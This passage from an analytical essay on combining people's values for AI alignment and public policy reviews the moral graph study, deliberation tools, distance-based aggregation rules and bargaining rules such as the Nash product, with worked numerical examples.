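They did propose involving participants by having software find the people whose choices and explanations conflict most, then ask them whether it had interpreted their explanations correctly. In a simulation that used the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers, this did no better than picking people at random. The annotations also leave out participants who wrote nothing. 876 participants gave a reason, and the other 500 are represented only by their points.

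The choice of method also changed the average ranking of values, which illustrates Baum's point about measurement. Leadership ranked first when the researchers used only explanations and at or near the bottom when they used only points. A council that wanted to know whether its residents value leadership would get opposite answers from the same consultation, depending on the method.

### Interviews and the moral graph

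In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that a single word such as "honesty" carries too little information to guide an AI system. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for a proper talk, but only the second check reflects a value in this sense.

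Five hundred Americans took part in a test of the moral graph, the map of wiser and less wise values that Edelman and Klingefjord proposed. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the sample was matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Each participant first picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant then discussed with a GPT-4 chatbot what an AI should consider when answering. If they began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their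 own. It then wrote a "values card" listing these considerations, which the participant could edit. The researchers report that 97% of participants got a card.

In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and each participant read three of them. In one story, the value changed from offering a user a list of viewpoints to helping her put her own understanding into words. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context in which it applies, so a value's ranking can depend on the context.

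To find the wisest values in each context, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. It lets votes build on one another. If some participants think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value D is wiser than A, the support A won over B also helps D, even if nobody compared B with D.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small loop of arrows, which the researchers ignored. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The abstract also says that 89% thought the final graph was fair, but participants were asked about only a small part of it. The researchers showed each participant their own value and two neighbouring ones, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether their own value's position was fair. It is still encouraging that so many people accepted a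 result that placed someone else's value above theirs.

The researchers also tested whether the graph would pick out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them was "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario. Only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) produced that value, so most participants with this experience put forward something else.

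The stories are a more serious worry because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding to good writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed.

Some of the agreement may also come from the choice of question. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can still agree that a chatbot should treat a frightened girl with kindness and help her think. The researchers think many such conflicts are illusory because slogans hide shared values. That is probably true of some conflicts, but a legislature would still have to decide what the law is, and this graph would not help it much.

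The sample also limits the argument about catastrophe. The researchers studied only Americans because of cost, so whose values were counted depended partly on the research budget. They say it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Even a sample that matches the US population on age, sex and politics may differ from it in other ways, such as how comfortable people are discussing morality with a chatbot.

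Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, question whether anyone can collect values fully in advance. They argue that much of what people value is tacit, meaning that it guides their actions but they can't state it, and that it comes out only when something goes wrong. They asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when an AI assistant's response didn't fit the situation. In workshops two weeks later, the participants identified which values had been at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability. The participants had experienced these moments mostly as unexpected answers or failed tasks, and less as ethical violations.

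The group was small and came from the authors' academic networks, but the idea is plausible because people often find out what matters to them when they lose it. Letting users correct an AI research assistant as they go along makes sense, but this approach is less suitable for catastrophic risks, where people would need to have expressed the relevant value before the first serious failure.

### Deliberation

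The main alternative to calculating a group's values is to let people discuss them. In a citizens' assembly, for example, members hear evidence, question one another and draft a common position. They may change their views, and they can raise considerations that no survey designer thought of.

Polis is an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's statements without writing replies. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan process combined Polis with public meetings, most famously in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. The AI company Anthropic used Polis to gather principles from the public for one of its models.

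Klingefjord and colleagues complain that this approach favours statements that are too vague to be useful. "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" were among those that did well in Anthropic's exercise. The researchers also compared the moral graph with two Polis exercises they ran with equivalent samples. The moral graph scored higher on every question they asked about legitimacy, including whether participants trusted the process, but they were comparing a method they had invented with a rival. Their complaint about vagueness is more convincing, because anyone can read the statements and see how little guidance they would give a developer.

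Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in 2024, uses a language model to mediate discussions in small groups. Each member writes down an opinion, and the model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses a voting rule to choose one. Members then criticise the chosen statement, and the model revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and the views within groups often moved closer together. The machine aggregates preferences as part of a deliberation, so aggregation and deliberation can be combined. Its success shows that people can agree on a text, which is easier than agreeing on how much each of their values should count.

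Abia Alonso and colleagues describe aggregation as fast and say it requires no recruiting, because a computer can produce the result in one step. But somebody has to collect the individual value systems first. In Súdwest-Fryslân, that meant consulting more than a thousand people and having annotators read thousands of explanations. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a municipality short of money could avoid an expensive survey by asking a citizens' panel to draft a shared value system. Aggregation is cheaper when the data already exist or when very many people must take part. Otherwise a panel is often cheaper, although a few dozen people can't represent a city as precisely as a good sample of thousands.

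Aggregation is also more consistent, because applying the same rule to the same value systems always produces the same answer, whereas two panels in the same city might reach different conclusions because of who spoke first. However, only the calculation is consistent in this way. Two reasonable ways of estimating people's values can produce very different inputs, as the Dutch results for leadership show.

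Group pressure is the main risk of deliberation. Members may keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, or talk one another into more extreme positions. People who answer alone avoid this, although a participant who reads GPT-4's stories alone can still be persuaded by them. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest the Delphi method as a compromise, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds before the organisers combine the final answers. The experts still learn something from one another, without much of the pressure to please colleagues.

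Deliberation is best at giving people the chance to change their minds. Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging values, or picking the most popular ones, because it cuts off moral learning. In their own study, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants, even though they never met. These answers don't show that anyone's values changed. The chance to learn probably matters more for risks from advanced AI than for a park or a cycle lane, since most people have had little reason to think about those risks before someone asks. It seems sensible to let people deliberate before aggregating their views, as some participatory budgets do by holding debates before the vote.

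### When people mean different things by the same value

Good information about each person's values may still not be enough, because people can use the same word for opposite things. Some people associate security with gun control, and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. If a survey asks both groups how much security matters, both may say it matters most.

Researchers could average what people mean by a value such as security. Suppose half the population thinks that carrying a gun is as good as possible for security (+1), and the other half thinks it is as bad as possible (−1). The average is 0, so the group's idea of security is neutral about guns, a view almost nobody holds. The average would also be 0 if everyone thought guns had nothing to do with security, so an official who saw only the average couldn't tell fierce disagreement from indifference.

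Abia Alonso criticises the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues because it combines what people mean by each value in one step and how much they care about it in another. The consensus could therefore give security a very high weight, because everyone cares about it, but use a meaning of security that no one holds. Averaging works better when people differ only slightly, for example about how much a lower speed limit improves road safety.

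He prefers to split the value in two. "Private security" would cover a person's ability to defend themselves, and "collective security" would cover the safety of the public. Everyone can then accept the same two definitions and disagree only about how much weight each value gets. Suppose carrying a gun scores +1 for private security and −1 for collective security. A gun owner might put 0.8 of her weight on private security and 0.2 on collective security, while her neighbour does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives 0.5 for each value, so the overall score for carrying a gun is again 0.

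Splitting the value shows officials that the zero comes from two strong and opposed concerns, and which people hold them, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It also means someone has to discover the different meanings before asking people for their weights. Abia Alonso and colleagues accept that shared definitions may lose some moral nuance. The values cards in the moral graph study split values much more finely. "Honesty", for example, can become separate values about admitting the limits of one's evidence, choosing words that others won't misread, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

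Even if two people never agree about guns, discussion may help them agree on what they are disagreeing about, which social choice theorists call a meta-agreement. They might both accept that the question is how to balance self-defence against public safety. That would give researchers the shared definitions they need before they aggregate people's values.

The remaining option is to group people who mean similar things and work out a separate consensus for each cluster. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do this with the European data by looking for communities of countries that converge on shared value systems. Clustering preserves what people mean, and it suits decisions that can differ from one group to another. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate AI models for disputes in which no value satisfies both sides. But neighbours can't live under different gun laws, and two groups can't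 each have their own policy on whether to build an AI system that might kill everyone. For decisions like these, someone still has to combine the clusters or choose between them.

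## Choosing the rule that combines the values

Researchers who want one consensus for a whole group usually look for the value system closest to everyone's own, which they call distance-based aggregation. Moving the consensus towards one person often moves it away from another, so someone has to decide how to weigh people's distances against each other.

Abia Alonso illustrates the choice with the numbers 5, 9 and 10. These could be three residents' answers when a city asks how much quiet streets matter, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the city wants to minimize the total gap between the result and the three answers, it should choose the median, 9. The gaps are 4, 0 and 1, which add up to 5. Choosing 8 would bring the result one point closer to the first resident's answer but one point further from each of the others, raising the total to 6.

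The city could instead square each gap before adding, so that one large gap counts for more than several small ones. The best answer is then the mean, 8, where the squares add up to 14, compared with 17 at the median. Or the city could minimize the largest gap by choosing the mid-range, 7.5, which is halfway between the lowest and highest answers and leaves nobody more than 2.5 points away.

One formula covers all three rules. For a possible group answer x, it raises each gap to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

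```
distance(x) = ( |5 − x|^p + |9 − x|^p + |10 − x|^p )^(1/p)
```

The distance parameter p sets how much influence the people furthest from the result have over it. The answer with the smallest distance is the median when p = 1 and the mean when p = 2. As p grows, the largest gap dominates the sum, and at p = infinity only that gap counts, which gives the mid-range.

The choice of p matters most when a few people disagree with nearly everyone else. Suppose 100 people say what chance of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. Ninety-nine say 0% and one says 20%. The group's answer is 0% at p = 1, 0.2% at p = 2, 1.8% at p = 3, 7.5% at p = 10 and 10% at p = infinity. A high p produces a much more dangerous answer here and would also reward someone who exaggerated, although researchers usually present it as the fairer choice.

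### What the ethical labels mean

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = infinity egalitarian, because it helps whoever is furthest away. They connect p = infinity to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Abia Alonso also links p = infinity to Rawls, but uses "egalitarian" for p = 2. The labels go back to González-Pachón and Romero, who developed this family of rules and gave an ethical interpretation only for p = 1 and p = infinity.

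The labels are misleading even at the two ends. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare. Minimising total distance would do that only if everyone's welfare fell by the same amount for each unit of distance between their values and the group's. Rawls was concerned with people who have the least income, wealth and similar goods, but the distance in these formulas measures how unusual someone's values are, not how badly off they are.

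Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = infinity for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, where a small minority has a lot at stake. This would work as they hope only if the people who need ramps also hold the most extreme values in the data. For example, if a wheelchair user's values are exactly average for her city and a rich man thinks the city should spend nothing on anyone, the rule moves the consensus towards him and does nothing for her. A city that wants to protect disabled residents could give their answers more weight or guarantee access by law.

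They also suggest an intermediate p to correct for low turnout among poorer residents. This has the same weakness, because the poorer residents who don't vote may not have unusual values. Giving more weight to the answers of those who do take part corrects for low turnout more directly.

### The regression method

Lera-Leri and colleagues first proposed their method in 2022 and developed it further in 2024. It combines what people mean by each value separately from how much they care about it, and minimises the same kind of distance in both steps:

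```
distance = ( Σ influence(i) × |answer(i, j) − group(j)|^p )^(1/p)
```

The sum runs over every person i and every question j. The influence term is what lets a designer weight countries by population.

They proved that finding the smallest distance is equivalent to a regression problem. Regression finds the numbers that best predict a set of data. Here the data are everyone's answers, and the prediction is the group's answers, which should fit the data as closely as possible. Statisticians already have reliable algorithms for this kind of regression, so the group's answers can be computed at any p, whereas González-Pachón and Romero could compute a result only for p = 1 and p = infinity. At p = 2, the result is the weighted average.

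The researchers applied the method to rankings of five values by 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation, and the results are less reassuring than the mathematics. The table gives each value's position in the group's ranking, from 1 (most important) to 5 (least important).

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
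| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

At p = infinity, every value comes out in the middle, because a value lands there whenever at least one person puts it first and another puts it last. This is very likely among 795 people and almost certain among millions. An official who used this rule would learn nothing about what residents care about. The rule becomes less informative as the public grows, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to combine the values of all humanity.

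The step that combines meanings failed at both extremes of p. Each person's table marked whether a value was relevant to an energy policy, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. At p = 1, the group's table takes the median of these entries, which is 0 unless at least half of participants say yes. Even the most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, applied to only 45.2% of participants, so every entry was 0 and no value counted as relevant to any policy. At p = infinity, every entry was 0.5. Only an intermediate rule such as the mean preserved the differences between policies.

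In the European data, the choice of p can decide which value wins. With countries weighted by population, religiosity's share was 0.444 at p = 1, 0.495 at p = 2, 0.521 at p = 3 and 0.580 at p = infinity, so permissiveness leads under the first two rules and religiosity under the other two. At p = infinity, only the two most extreme countries affect the result, and their populations don't matter. The share of 0.580 is halfway between Georgia, where 94% of people call religion important, and the Czech Republic, where 22% do.

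Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to calculate the consensus for many values of p and see how it changes. In the European data, the consensus is practically the same as at p = infinity once p reaches about 6 or 7, but in the Dutch data this happens only at about 13 to 15. A city therefore can't expect a p copied from another city's study to strike the same balance. In the Dutch rankings, they found that going from p = 1 to p = infinity reduced the largest gap between a participant and the group from three places to two, but raised the average gap by up to 8%. Officials still have to decide whether that trade-off is worth making.

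### Matching weights or matching judgements

Abia Alonso objects that this method does nothing to keep the group's decisions close to those its members would make. He compares two rules for cases where people agree on what the values mean but weight them differently.

The simpler rule, which he calls value-oriented aggregation, matches people's weights. It chooses the group weights that minimise this distance:

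```
( Σ |weight person k gives value i − group weight of value i|^p )^(1/p)
```

The sum runs over all people and all values, and the group weights must add up to one, with none below zero.

His other rule, action-oriented aggregation, matches people's judgements of actions. A person's judgement of an action is a weighted sum of how good or bad it is according to each value:

```
judgement(k, a) = Σ weight person k gives value i × score of action a under value i
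```

The rule calculates the group's judgement in the same way from the group weights, and chooses the weights that minimise this distance:

```
( Σ |judgement(k, a) − group judgement(a)|^p )^(1/p)
```

This sum runs over all people and all actions. The full version also includes judgements of not doing each action.

In the commuting example, three residents each put all their weight on a different value. Commuting by private car scores +1 for personal freedom, −1 for the environment and −1 for efficient transport, so the residents' judgements of it are +1, −1 and −1. Abia Alonso reports that matching weights gives each value a third of the total weight for any p. The group's judgement of car commuting is then 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3, or −1/3.

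Matching judgements gives an answer that depends on p:

| | Freedom | Environment | Efficiency | Group judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| p = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| p = infinity | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

At p = 1 the group's judgement is −1, the median of the three, which leaves freedom out of the consensus, just as a two-to-one vote would. At p = infinity the judgement is 0, halfway between the extremes, so one resident has as much influence as the other two combined. If the city has to either encourage car commuting or not, a judgement of 0 doesn't favour either choice.

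Matching judgements depends less on how researchers divide up the list of values, so they are less likely to influence the result by accident. In this example, the environment and efficiency lead to the same judgement of car commuting, so a researcher could reasonably have merged them into one value. Under matching weights at p = infinity, merging them would give freedom 1/2 instead of 1/3, whereas matching judgements gives freedom 1/2 either way.

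The disadvantage is that someone has to list the actions and score them in advance. Abia Alonso recommends matching judgements when the options are known, as in a city budget, and matching weights when they are not, as with AI systems that act in open-ended situations. His advice is sensible, but it means that the rule designed to keep a group's decisions close to its members' decisions is poorly suited to open-ended AI systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

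Even with a list of actions, similar judgements don't guarantee similar decisions. If a resident scores a project at +0.05 and the group scores it at −0.05, their judgements are very close, but she would approve the project and the group would reject it. Abia Alonso and colleagues later proposed a more direct aim, called minimal decision divergence. In a participatory budget, for example, they would look for the value system that leads the group to fund a set of projects as similar as possible to the sets citizens would fund under their own value systems. They had not yet built a method for this when they wrote the paper.

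### Whether there is only one answer

Abia Alonso claims to prove that both rules have a unique answer whenever p is greater than 1. The commuting example disproves this for the rule that matches judgements. At p = 2 the best group judgement is −1/3, and the group reaches it by giving freedom a weight of 1/3. The other 2/3 can go to the environment, efficiency or any mixture of the two, because the action scores −1 on both. For example, the weights 1/3, 2/3 and 0 fit the residents' judgements exactly as well as equal thirds.

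The mistake in the proof is to conclude that there is only one best set of weights because, for p between 1 and infinity, there is only one best set of group judgements. Different weights can produce the same judgements. In general, the actions determine the weights only if every change in the weights would alter at least one judgement. A group with four values can choose three weights freely, because the weights must sum to one, so determining them usually requires at least three judgements that differ in suitable ways.

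This doesn't affect the city's decision about cars, but it becomes a problem if officials reuse the weights for another decision. Suppose they are considering a bypass through a nature reserve, which scores 0 for freedom, −1 for the environment and +1 for efficiency. With weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 0, the group's judgement of the bypass is −2/3. With weights of 1/3, 0 and 2/3, it is +2/3. The residents' views are the same in both cases, so the decision would depend on which of the equally good answers the software returned.

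The rule that matches weights can also have several answers. In the commuting example at p = 1, every set of weights is equally good. Equal thirds leave each resident at a distance of 4/3, for a total of 4. Giving all the weight to freedom leaves one resident at a distance of 0 and the other two at 2, which also adds up to 4. Abia Alonso accepts that ties can occur at p = 1 but expects the tied answers to be close together, whereas here they are as far apart as possible.

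The claim can also fail for this rule at p = infinity. Suppose one person's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and another's are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The largest gap is smallest when the first value has a weight of 0.4, and any split of the remaining 0.6 between the other two works if each gets at least 0.1.

The rule that matches judgements has a simple fix. Among the answers that fit people's judgements equally well, a designer could choose the one closest to people's average weights. In the commuting example at p = 2, this gives equal thirds, as Abia Alonso also reports.

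In his comparison on random data with ten people and ten values, the two rules never ranked the values in the same order at p = 1, and always did at p = 2, where the average weights are a best answer for both. He averaged ten trials for each combination, with between one and ten actions. The trials with ten values and four or fewer actions had too few judgements to determine the weights, so part of the disagreement he measured may come from arbitrary choices between ties.

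### The European result recalculated

Abia Alonso also tested his rules on the European Values Study, using 36 countries and four values: religiousness, permissiveness, liberalism and conservatism. He based each country's weights for liberalism and conservatism on the shares of its people who placed themselves on the political left or right. Divorce scores −0.01 under religiousness, 0.51 under permissiveness, 0.37 under liberalism and 0.16 under conservatism. Same-sex parenting scores −0.29, 0.20, 0.11 and −0.17 in the same order.

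When he matched judgements, changing p from 2 to infinity hardly changed the group's opinions of divorce and same-sex parenting, calculated by multiplying the weights by the scores. It did reorder the values, moving liberalism from last place to first and cutting the weight on permissiveness by more than half. But because the opinions stayed nearly the same, this reordering is not strong evidence that the choice of p transforms the consensus.

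| | Religiousness | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Divorce | Same-sex parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| p = infinity, reported weights | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| p = infinity, other weights | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

The last row shows a different set of weights, which puts religiousness first. It gives the same two judgements to two decimal places and fits the countries' judgements as well as the reported weights do. Two judgements can't determine four weights, so the data don't show that liberalism comes first at p = infinity.

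Abia Alonso constructed the data so that every country puts half its weight on religiousness and permissiveness together, and half on liberalism and conservatism. The weights in the last row keep that balance, which is a reason to prefer them. The reported weights put only 35% on religiousness and permissiveness, unlike any country in the data.

The assumption that a value has the same meaning everywhere causes a further problem. Georgia's weights are 0.47 on religiousness, 0.38 on conservatism, 0.12 on liberalism and 0.03 on permissiveness. With Europe-wide scores, these weights give Georgia a calculated judgement of about +0.12 on divorce, or mild approval. But in the country data that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, religious Georgians rate divorce at −0.50 and non-religious Georgians at −0.32. The rule therefore keeps the consensus close to an opinion that Georgians don't hold. Abia Alonso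 says that the survey doesn't fit his definition of values well, so the fault may be more in the data than in the rule. Still, anyone who matches judgements should first check that the calculated judgements resemble people's real ones.

### Arrow's theorem and what weights can avoid

Arrow's theorem is the best-known reason to doubt that any rule can combine people's views fairly. It applies when two or more people rank at least three options, and someone wants a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

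- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone places C.
- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one resident ranks freedom first, then the environment, then efficiency. Another ranks the environment first, then efficiency, then freedom. A third ranks efficiency first, then freedom, then the environment. Two of the three prefer freedom to the environment, two prefer the environment to efficiency, and two prefer efficiency to freedom. Each value loses a majority vote to one of the others, so none can be ranked first.

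Distance-based rules for rankings avoid the circle by giving up the third condition. In the Dutch case, Lera-Leri and colleagues average people's positions at p = 2. If someone moves cooperation from below both leadership and nature to between them, leadership and nature go from one place apart to two in that person's ranking. The group's order of those two may then change, even though nobody has changed their mind about them. The Kemeny rule, which Abia Alonso and colleagues cite as a classic distance-based method, also breaks the third condition. It chooses the ranking that disagrees with people's rankings on the fewest pairs.

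Weights contain more information than rankings, and Arrow's proof doesn't apply to every rule that uses them. Averaging the weights people give each value meets versions of all four of his conditions. The result is always consistent, it respects unanimous views, no single person dictates it, and its order of A and B depends only on the weights people give to A and B.

But the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even when we know how strongly each person feels, if those strengths can't be compared between people. Averaging weights avoids the impossibility only by assuming that a weight of 0.1 means the same for everyone. Since each person's weights must add up to one, the method also gives someone who cares passionately about every value the same total as someone who hardly cares about any. This may be a fair way to treat people as equals, but it is a moral choice that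 no survey can confirm.

Requiring each person's weights to add up to one also brings back a version of the problem with irrelevant options. Suppose a city asks two people about values A and B. One gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and the other gives them 0.45 and 0.55, so A leads on average by 0.525 to 0.475. The city then adds a value C to the list. The first person gives C 0.60, leaving 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B. The second gives C nothing and keeps the same weights for A and B. A now averages 0.345 and B 0.355, so B leads, even though neither person has changed how much A matters compared with B. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the order of the values already on it by adding another.

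The average is also a special case because the city can average the weight of each value separately and the results still add up to one. In the commuting city, the separate medians would all be 0 and the separate mid-ranges would all be 1/2. Neither set adds up to one, so at these settings of p the weight of each value has to depend on the others. This makes p = 2 a reasonable default when people agree on what the values mean. It is easy to explain, the average weights are always a best answer, and unusual views count without dominating. Arrow's theorem is thus no obstacle to computing a consensus. The fourth premise of the argument about catastrophe, that researchers can compute a fair aggregate, depends more on whether people accept the moral choices built into the calculation.

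### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method for reaching several agreements starts from each participant's value system and two limits on how far that person is willing to move, one for what the values mean and one for how much they matter. The method links two people if the differences between their value systems are within both people's limits. Each person's value system then moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original values pull it back. After each step, the method removes links between people who are too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough. It ends with separate groups, each with a shared value system.

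The method assumes that people resist change more on values they care about. In one of the paper's examples, friends are choosing how to travel, and two of them rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety. One puts a weight of 0.6 on safety and the other 0.3. If the group moved the rating to 4, the formula would give the first friend a loss of about 6.3 and the second a loss of about 2.0. The researchers call the negative of this loss "utility", but like the other distances in this literature, it measures closeness to a person's own value system, not their welfare.

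The limits are a good idea because they let people refuse a consensus that is too far from what they believe. However, the procedure may not fully enforce them, because it compares people's current positions with one another and never with where each person started. For example, suppose four people start at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each will accept a difference of up to 1.1. Each person is linked to the next, and the links survive as everyone moves inwards. All four could settle at 1.5, which is more than 1.1 from where the first and last people started.

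Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch and European data. None of the participants had said how far they would move, so the researchers set the same limits for everyone, based on the distances between pairs of participants. With the strictest limits, the 876 Dutch participants formed 45 groups, one large and many containing a single person. With limits at the median distance, they formed eight groups, and with the loosest limits, they formed one.

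The eight groups wanted quite different things. When the researchers used each group's agreed values to rank the six energy policies, becoming a major energy supplier came first for one group and last for another. A single average would have hidden that disagreement from the municipality.

The 36 European countries formed 11 groups with the strictest limits and two with the median limits. One of the two was mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity, while the other was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. Under religiosity, same-sex parenting scores −0.62 in one group's agreement and 0.11 in the other's. The paper's text attributes the higher scores to the more religious group, but this is probably a labelling mistake, since Georgia's scores in the earlier country data are strongly negative and Denmark's are positive. The single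 consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated at p = 2, with countries counting equally, scores −0.22, which is far from both groups' scores.

The researchers report that people ended up substantially closer to their agreed value systems than under the older method. Some of that improvement is automatic, because dividing people into more groups always makes it easier to fit each group. In the extreme case, 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. The researchers also compared their results with the older method only at p = 1 and p = infinity, although p = 2 would have been the fairest comparison because their measure of closeness uses squared differences. Still, the tests show that even two agreements describe Europe much better than one.

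For decisions that everyone has to share, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest combining the groups' agreements in a second round. That round needs its own rule for how much influence each group has. If each of the 45 Dutch groups counted equally, a person alone in a group would have as much say as everyone in the largest group combined. If each group counted in proportion to its size and the second round used averages, the result would be close to the average of all 876 people, which is the kind of single consensus the groups were meant to replace.

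## Limiting what the combined values may permit

A fair way of combining values can still lead to a terrible decision. The "worst case" may mean either the person whom a decision serves worst or the worst outcome that could follow from it. If a dam floods one village, the villagers are the people it serves worst, even if it stands for centuries. The worst outcome may be that the dam bursts and drowns the whole valley, which could happen even if everyone there shares its electricity equally.

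A rule that protects against one of these may do nothing about the other. Setting p to infinity doesn't reliably protect against either, because it favours the person with the most unusual values.

### Three groups and three plans

Suppose a country has to choose one of three plans for using advanced AI. Its people belong to a large group (60%), a middle group (30%) and a small group (10%). Each group scores the plans, with 0 meaning no better than having no agreed plan. Assume for now that a point is worth the same to everyone.

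| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (60%) | 100 | 70 | 62 |
| Middle group (30%) | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Small group (10%) | 0 | 60 | 62 |

The country could weight each group's score by its size and add up the results. X then gets 60 + 24 + 0 = 84, compared with 69 for Y and 62 for Z. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of sum by asking which society people would choose if they were equally likely to be anyone in it. Someone choosing this way would expect an average of 84 points from X, but would have a one in ten chance of getting zero.

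If the country wants to do its best for the worst-served group, it should compare the lowest score under each plan. These are 0, 60 and 62, so it should choose Z. Compared with Y, Z gives the small group 2 more points and everyone else 8 fewer.

The mathematician John Nash proposed another solution in 1950, for people who can each walk away from a deal. It starts from each side's fallback, meaning what that side would have if they reached no agreement. The best deal is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. To take account of the size of the groups, the country can raise each gain to the power of the group's share of the population:

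```
Nash product = (large group's gain)^0.6 × (middle group's gain)^0.3 × (small group's gain)^0.1
```

If every group's fallback is 0, each group's gain equals its score. The product for X is 0 because the small group gains nothing. The product is 68.9 for Y and 62 for Z, so the country should choose Y.

The Nash product guarantees the small group something, but perhaps not much. If X gave that group 5 points instead of 0, the product for X would be 69.3, and X would beat Y, which gives the small group 60 points.

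These scores describe what happens if each plan works. Suppose that Y and Z each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, that X carries none, and that every group scores extinction at −1,000. This risk lowers the small group's expected score to about 58.9 under Y and 60.9 under Z. Z is still the best plan for the worst-served group, even though it could kill everyone. If the country instead chose the plan with the lowest chance of extinction, it would choose X and the small group would get nothing.

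People could avoid this result by giving extinction a much worse score, such as −100,000. Both risky plans would then have negative scores, and X would be best even for the worst-served group. So a rule that protects the worst-served group can also prevent the worst outcome, but only if people give that outcome a bad enough score and agree on how likely it is, which they often don't.

### How a threat changes the answer

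The Nash product depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree, so a group can gain by making failure worse for the others. Suppose the large group can credibly threaten to push the other two groups down to −50 if there is no deal, while its own fallback stays at 0. Ignoring the risk of extinction again, the gains are now:

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group's gain | 100 | 70 | 62 |
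| Middle group's gain | 130 | 120 | 112 |
| Small group's gain | 50 | 110 | 112 |
| Nash product | 100.9 | 86.1 | 78.5 |

X now has the largest product. The small group's score of 0 under X used to count as no gain, but compared with −50 it counts as a gain of 50. X looks like a bargain that benefits everyone, even though nobody's opinion of the plans has changed. The large group ends up with 30 more points than under Y and the small group with 60 fewer, and the large group never has to carry out its threat. Threatening the small group with −6 instead of −50 would be enough to get this result.

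The weighted sum and the worst-served rule don't use fallbacks, so the threat doesn't affect them. The Nash product finds compromises better than either of them, but it rewards whoever can do the most damage. In talks about advanced AI, a government that could shut down its rivals' power grids would get better terms for that reason alone.

The groups could agree to fix the fallback at what each would have if nobody harmed anyone else. They would then have to distinguish harming someone from refusing to help them. A company that sabotages a country's hospitals is clearly making a threat, while one that stops selling them AI services is withdrawing a benefit. But if the hospitals can no longer run without those services, patients may suffer as much as they would from sabotage.

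The example also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's scores. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) drops that assumption for an extreme case, in which agents with different values live in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. It treats their cooperation as a bargaining problem in which each agent is uncertain about what the others value and what situation they are in. Groups within one country can at least ask each other what they value, although they may not get honest answers.

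### Rights, supermajorities, vetoes and reversible decisions

The country could protect the small group with a right. Suppose its constitution forbids any plan that leaves a group with fewer than 50 points, however high the total. This rules out X, and of the remaining plans, Y has the highest weighted sum. A right not to be harmed deliberately would also rule out the large group's threat.

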